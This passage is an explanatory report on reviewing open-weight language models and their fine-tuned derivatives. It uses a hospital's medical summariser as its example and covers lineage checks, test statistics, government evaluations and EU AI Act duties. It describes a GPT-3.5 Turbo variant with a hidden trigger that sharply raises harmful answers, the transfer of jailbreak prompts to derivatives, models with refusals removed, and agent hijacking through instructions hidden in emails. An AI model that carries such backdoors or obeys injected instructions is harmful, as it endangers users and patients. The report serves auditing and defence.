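Those controls have gaps. In 2023 OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 plainly harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues gave it, although GPT-4 labelled all 100 as harmful. No filter for harmful data can catch Alpaca, because the dataset contains nothing harmful. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behaviour. Qi's team produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful instructions normally and to 63.3% when a hidden trigger was present.

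A provider that discovers such a model later can still switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask people to stop using the old one but, as with StoryWriter, cannot delete their copies. Correcting a base model also doesn't fix models already derived from it unless their makers adopt the correction.

Defenders of open release can reply that much of what outsiders know about these failures came from downloadable models. Qi's team could upload training data to GPT-3.5 Turbo, choose the number of passes through the data and read the model's answers. This access let them show that refusals had weakened, but not whether the model still recognised harmful requests. Cao and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues and Nadaf all had to read or change activations, and their findings may also help developers of proprietary models.

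This is a strong argument for releasing some models, but it does not show which ones to release. Cao's largest model had 32 billion parameters and Nadaf's had 14 billion, both small fractions of Kimi K3's size. Researchers could have done the same work if developers had kept their largest models private, though they would not have known whether the results hold at that scale. People who want to misuse a model have the most to gain from the largest ones.

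## How a specialised model built on open weights can be reviewed

Suppose a hospital wants a model that summarises patient records for its doctors. It downloads a medical chat model that another group made from Qwen3.5-27B, one of the open-weight models in the Stanford tests on patient notes. The hospital fine-tunes this model on 5,000 of its own records, each paired with a doctor-written summary. The records average 50,000 tokens, and the longest reach 150,000.

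Alibaba trained these weights first, followed by the makers of the medical version and then the hospital. Any safety report from Alibaba describes Qwen3.5-27B before the two later rounds of training, and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways its makers did not intend. The hospital therefore has to review the finished model. The table lists what each part of an open release adds to that review.

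| Step | Weights | Data | Training code | What a reviewer of a proprietary model takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the ancestors | Compare the model with its supposed parent | Check whether the model has learned the parent's training text | See which file training started from | Which model the provider started from |
| Inspect the added data | Little | Find errors, duplicates and private details | See how the program cut and formatted each record | Everything except the customer's own data |
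| Compare parent and derived model | Run both with identical settings | Check that no test question was in the training data | Retrain to separate the data's effect from chance | That neither model has changed and no hidden filter alters the answers |
| Test for medical errors | Study activations when the model makes a mistake | Look for the examples that taught the mistake | Correct the data and retrain | The provider's explanation of a mistake |
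| Test long records | Control compression and the maximum input | Compare test lengths with training lengths | See whether training cut long records | How the service handles very long inputs |
| Monitor use | Keep the version fixed | Check whether new patients resemble those in the training data | Rebuild the model after a correction | That the provider will announce changes |

### Identifying the model and its ancestors

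A model's page on Hugging Face has a field for its base model, but developers can leave it blank and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. The text of the model card does not always identify the base model either. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a program searched the cards of derived models for the names of other models and found the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases.

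The hospital needs this information partly for security. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research finding that prompts designed to break a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts designed to break unrelated models. One method of detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, also becomes less reliable without the base model's weights. If someone publishes an attack on Qwen3.5-27B, the hospital should know that its model may be vulnerable.

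Anyone with the weights of two models can check a claim that one was derived from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model's weights remain much closer to its parent's than to those of a model trained separately. In September 2024, the makers of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough fine-tune. Outsiders then compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up.

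Another method uses the model's predictions. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training text, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* proposes that models derived from the fine-tuned model inherit part of that increase. If the makers of the medical version published their data, the hospital could test whether its own model gives that text an unusually high probability.

After confirming the parent model, the hospital should record a hash of each weight file, which is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The name "Qwen3.5-27B" alone does not distinguish the original weights from a compressed or corrected copy.

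### Inspecting the added data

The hospital can check its own training examples for problems, some of which are easy to overlook. If its doctors leave allergies out of their summaries because the computer system displays them elsewhere, the model will learn to leave them out too. If the same patient appears in the training and test sets, the test will overstate how well the model handles new patients.

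Other problems are visible only in the training code. Suppose the program cuts each record to its first 8,192 tokens, while the doctor's summary covers all 50,000. Most of the facts in the summary are then missing from the truncated record, and training rewards the model for writing facts that are not in its input. A person checking the original records and summaries would find nothing wrong with them.

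For the earlier rounds of training, the hospital depends on what others have published. Han and Takahashi (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026) collected public derivatives of four small base models, and later of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. They filtered the model cards by keyword and had a language model judge whether each remaining card documented the training dataset and any safety-related aims or measures. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, 2026) used a program to extract standard fields from the pages of models with more than 100 downloads, whether or not the models were derivatives.

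In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models for safety keywords. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a smaller, more varied set, and *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models.

| Study | Models | Cards that identify training data | Cards that mention safety |
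|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Takahashi, four small base models | 2,688 derivatives | 13% | 5% |
| Han and Takahashi, Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 derivatives | 24% | 10% |
| Han and Takahashi, Qwen3.5-27B | 132 derivatives | 43% | 9% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | 39% | 10% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 | – | 75% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 | – | about 65% |
| Earlier study cited in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 | 14% | – |

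The safety figures differ so much mainly because the studies counted different things. A general warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can be enough to pass a keyword search, and Chae and colleagues complain that many cards offer little more. Erfan's program applied a stricter test, checking for a safety-risk assessment. Han and Takahashi's count may miss some cards, because their keyword filter removed about half of the small models' cards before the judge read any. The count also includes cards that mention safety only to say that the developer has removed the model's refusals. The share of derivatives with published safety tests could therefore be even lower than 5% to 10%.

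Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card covered safety and governance. The developer was a much better predictor. Meta and Google generally wrote more than Alibaba's Qwen team.

### Running the same tests on parent and derived model

The hospital should test Qwen3.5-27B, the medical version and its own model on the same questions with the same settings. If its own model does badly, this comparison shows which round of training introduced the problem.

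Han and Takahashi did this for eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. The table shows how five of them differed from the Instruct model, in points on a 100-point scale. Negative numbers are worse.

| Derived model | Purpose or data | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −12.5 |
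| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −5.4 |

A model's description was a poor guide to its safety results. Safety fell most in the model trained on content-safety data and improved in Vikhr-Instruct, whose model card has no safety note.

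On average, the eight models scored 4.9 points lower than the Instruct model on resisting harmful requests. However, one of the eight is Llama-3.2-1B, the base model from before Meta's safety training, and without it the average drop is 3.1 points. The models are also very small, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a 27-billion-parameter model.

The grading was also too unreliable to justify the decimal places in the scores. Three language models judged the answers, and in one large set of responses all three agreed only about 22% of the time. Han and Takahashi were testing a correction meant to restore safety, and for some groups of models, relying on a single judge would have made the correction appear harmful rather than beneficial. Clinicians at the hospital should check a sample of any automatic grades.

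Using the same prompts for both models makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the parent fails 6 of 300 requests and the hospital's model fails 15, including 3 that the parent also fails. The hospital's model then has 12 new failures and succeeds on 3 requests that the parent failed. If fine-tuning had made no real difference, each of those 15 changes would have been equally likely to be a new failure or a correction. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only 3.5% of the time, so the hospital would have fairly good evidence that its model had become worse.

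### What a test with no failures can show

General safety tests do not measure whether a summary is accurate. The hospital has to decide beforehand what counts as a serious error, such as inventing a diagnosis, omitting a current medicine or reporting a penicillin allergy that a later note cancels. Omissions were the main failure in the Stanford tests, so graders need to check for missing information as well as false statements.

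Suppose the hospital tests 300 summaries and finds no serious errors. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

If a model produces 300 summaries without a serious error, the upper limit on its error rate is still about 1%. A hospital that produces 20,000 summaries a year could therefore have about 200 with serious errors. One failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

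Ten summaries of the same patient's record at different dates are not independent trials, because they share most of their text and are likely to fail together. If the hospital takes 300 summaries from 30 patients, and failures within a patient have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. That leaves the equivalent of about 107 independent trials and an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2.8%.

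Graders can also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of serious errors and find none in 300 independent trials, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.25%.

### Repeating the test at realistic lengths

A good average can hide failures on the longest records, as it would have for the Finnish version of Llama. The hospital might test records of 10,000, 30,000, 60,000, 100,000 and 150,000 tokens. If it runs 300 trials in total, 60 at each length, and sees no failures at 150,000 tokens, the true failure rate at that length could still be as high as 4.9%. Ruling out a rate above 1% at every length takes 300 trials without a failure at each, or 1,500 altogether.

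Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each length separately. With five independent tests, the chance that all five limits are correct could be as low as 77%. To be 95% confident in all five, the hospital could use 99% confidence for each, which takes 459 trials per length, or 2,295 in total.

The 1,500 trials contain 105 million input tokens, which would cost $315 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3. Checking the summaries would cost far more, because a doctor would have to read the records. A 150,000-token record has about 112,000 words, which would take seven and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 300 records of that length would take more than a year of full-time work.

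Reviewers can reduce how much clinicians must read by inserting known facts into the records, such as an allergy and its later correction, and having a program check whether the model's summary handles them properly. This allows hundreds of trials at every record length, but it catches only the kinds of error someone thought to test for. Clinicians would still need to read a smaller random sample in full.

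The tests should use the exact set-up that doctors will use, including any compression and any rule for shortening records that are too long. The hospital controls both because it has its own copy of the weights. A proprietary service may shorten or summarise inputs in ways its customers cannot see.

### Monitoring the model in use

Once doctors are using the model, the hospital should log the version, the length of each record, whether the program cut the record short, and any corrections the doctor makes. Doctors will not notice every omission, so the hospital also needs to check a random sample of summaries. If 2% of summaries have serious errors and graders can recognise them, checking 50 a week gives a 64% chance of finding at least one in a given week and a 98% chance over four weeks.

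Downloaded weights do not change without the hospital's knowledge, but the records the model reads can change over time. A new department, a different note template or a move to another computer system can produce inputs unlike those in the original test. The hospital should rerun its tests after such changes, and whenever it replaces the weights, the software or the standing instructions.

Monitoring a specialised model also means following news about the models it was built from. The provider of a proprietary model can contact its customers about a fault, but Alibaba has no list of everyone who runs a derivative of Qwen3.5-27B.

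### What an official evaluation of a base model covers

Governments have begun testing open-weight models themselves. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and three weeks later the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public benchmarks to make sure it had set up the model correctly.

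CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private programming test CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

Z.ai had published no results on safeguards, so CAISI's were new. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks. However, it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models tested. Ten tasks is a small sample, so by the same calculation as for the hospital, the true refusal rate on such tasks could still be as high as 26%.

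CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. This matters for patient records, which can include letters and forms from outside the hospital.

A hospital that fine-tuned GLM-5.2 could not rely on these findings for its own model. CAISI tested the original model in a compressed format, with the developer's recommended settings, and did not test any version with its refusals removed. It warns that even the same model could give different results through another company's service. Chae and colleagues' proposed template for safety documentation also states that safety properties do not carry over to derivatives.

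Official testers also concentrate on the strongest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. CAISI later tested Kimi K3, which scored 32% on the exploit benchmark where GLM-5.2 had scored 21%. A hospital can learn little from these evaluations about how well a model writes medical summaries.

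### What the EU requires of developers and modifiers

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. MPT-30B is over this threshold, at 1.89 × 10²³ operations by Databricks' estimate, and MPT-7B is under it, at about 4 × 10²².

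Developers who put such a model on the EU market must publish a summary of the training data, keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and adopt a copyright policy. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed other obligations but not these, according to the law firm Steptoe.

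Developers of open models do not have to provide either kind of documentation if they offer the model free of charge and publish its weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

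Under this exemption, the developer of a smaller open model doesn't have to give the hospital the documentation that the developer of a comparable proprietary model must give its customers. The hospital can run its own tests, but they can't reveal everything the documentation would have included, such as where the training data came from.

Someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider under the Act only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Databricks estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning MPT-30B on one billion tokens therefore takes

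6 × 30 billion × 1 billion = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations

which is about 0.1% of its original training. Reaching a third would take about 350 billion tokens. MosaicML's own extension of MPT-7B to 8,000 tokens used half as many tokens as the original training, so an outside company doing the same would have exceeded a third. But even the extended model stayed below 10²³ operations, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models would probably not have applied.

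WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a fixed limit applies if a modifier can't find out how much computation the original training took. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The hospital's 5,000 records contain 250 million tokens, so one pass of fine-tuning takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.1% of the lower limit. Attention over long records would add to this, but the total would stay far below the limit.

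A modifier who exceeds the limit has to document only the change and the new training data. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### Extra duties for medical use

The Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which depend on what a product does, not how much computation went into it. MDCG (2025), guidance from a group of national medical-device authorities, explains how these rules apply to medicine. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an independent body to assess the device. The law requires this for all devices in the middle and upper risk classes, but not for most in the lowest.

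Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The guidance does not settle whether a record summariser qualifies. One that only shortens notes for easier reading is more likely to count as ordinary office software than one that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. The hospital would need legal advice on its own product, and how it describes the product's purpose could affect the answer.

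If a company sold the summariser as a medical device in one of the higher classes, it would need representative data that is as free of errors as possible, automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after the sale. The company could document its own records and tests, but probably not Alibaba's pretraining data. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It also lets the Commission remove AI Act requirements that duplicate existing device rules.

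The hospital in this example might avoid most of these duties. MDCG does not classify a device as high-risk if a health institution makes it for its own use. According to Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR*, such devices are also exempt from most ordinary medical-device rules if no equivalent approved product is available. The hospital could lose this status if it supplied the model to other hospitals or if a company began selling an approved equivalent.

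### Whether anyone does the reviewing

Supporters of open release argue that it lets many people examine a model. Three examples support this. CAISI's report includes safeguard results for GLM-5.2 that the developer had not produced. Outsiders checked Reflection-70B's weights, and Han and Takahashi could test other people's fine-tuned models without asking permission.

Government testers also review proprietary models. CAISI tested versions of Claude and GPT with some safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. With open weights, a university or hospital can run a similar test without the developer's agreement and repeat it later on the same version.

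The opposing argument is that responsibility is spread so widely that nobody reviews the final product. Each organisation in the chain can assume that another has done the review. Counts of model cards suggest that this often happens, since only about one card in ten mentions safety. Llama-3.1-8B alone has thousands of public derivatives, far more than government institutes could test.

The law could add to the problem in the hospital's case, because three exemptions together could leave its clinical model with no outside reviewer. The developer of the base model may be exempt from documenting it for others, the hospital's fine-tuning is far too small to make the hospital a provider, and a model for its own use is not high-risk. Each exemption has a reasonable purpose, and the hospital would still have its ordinary responsibilities to patients and the remaining conditions for in-house devices.

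A model whose documentation has no safety section may still have been tested, since a hospital that tests its model carefully has no obligation to publish the results. Many public derivatives are also hobby projects or experiments that no hospital would use. No comparable count exists for fine-tuned proprietary models because most are private, and their documentation could be better or worse than that of the models on Hugging Face.

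A survey of derived models in clinical use that recorded who tested each model, which version they tested and at what input lengths would provide better evidence. The studies of Hugging Face pages can't supply this because downloads and model cards don't show which models process patients' records or what tests their users ran.
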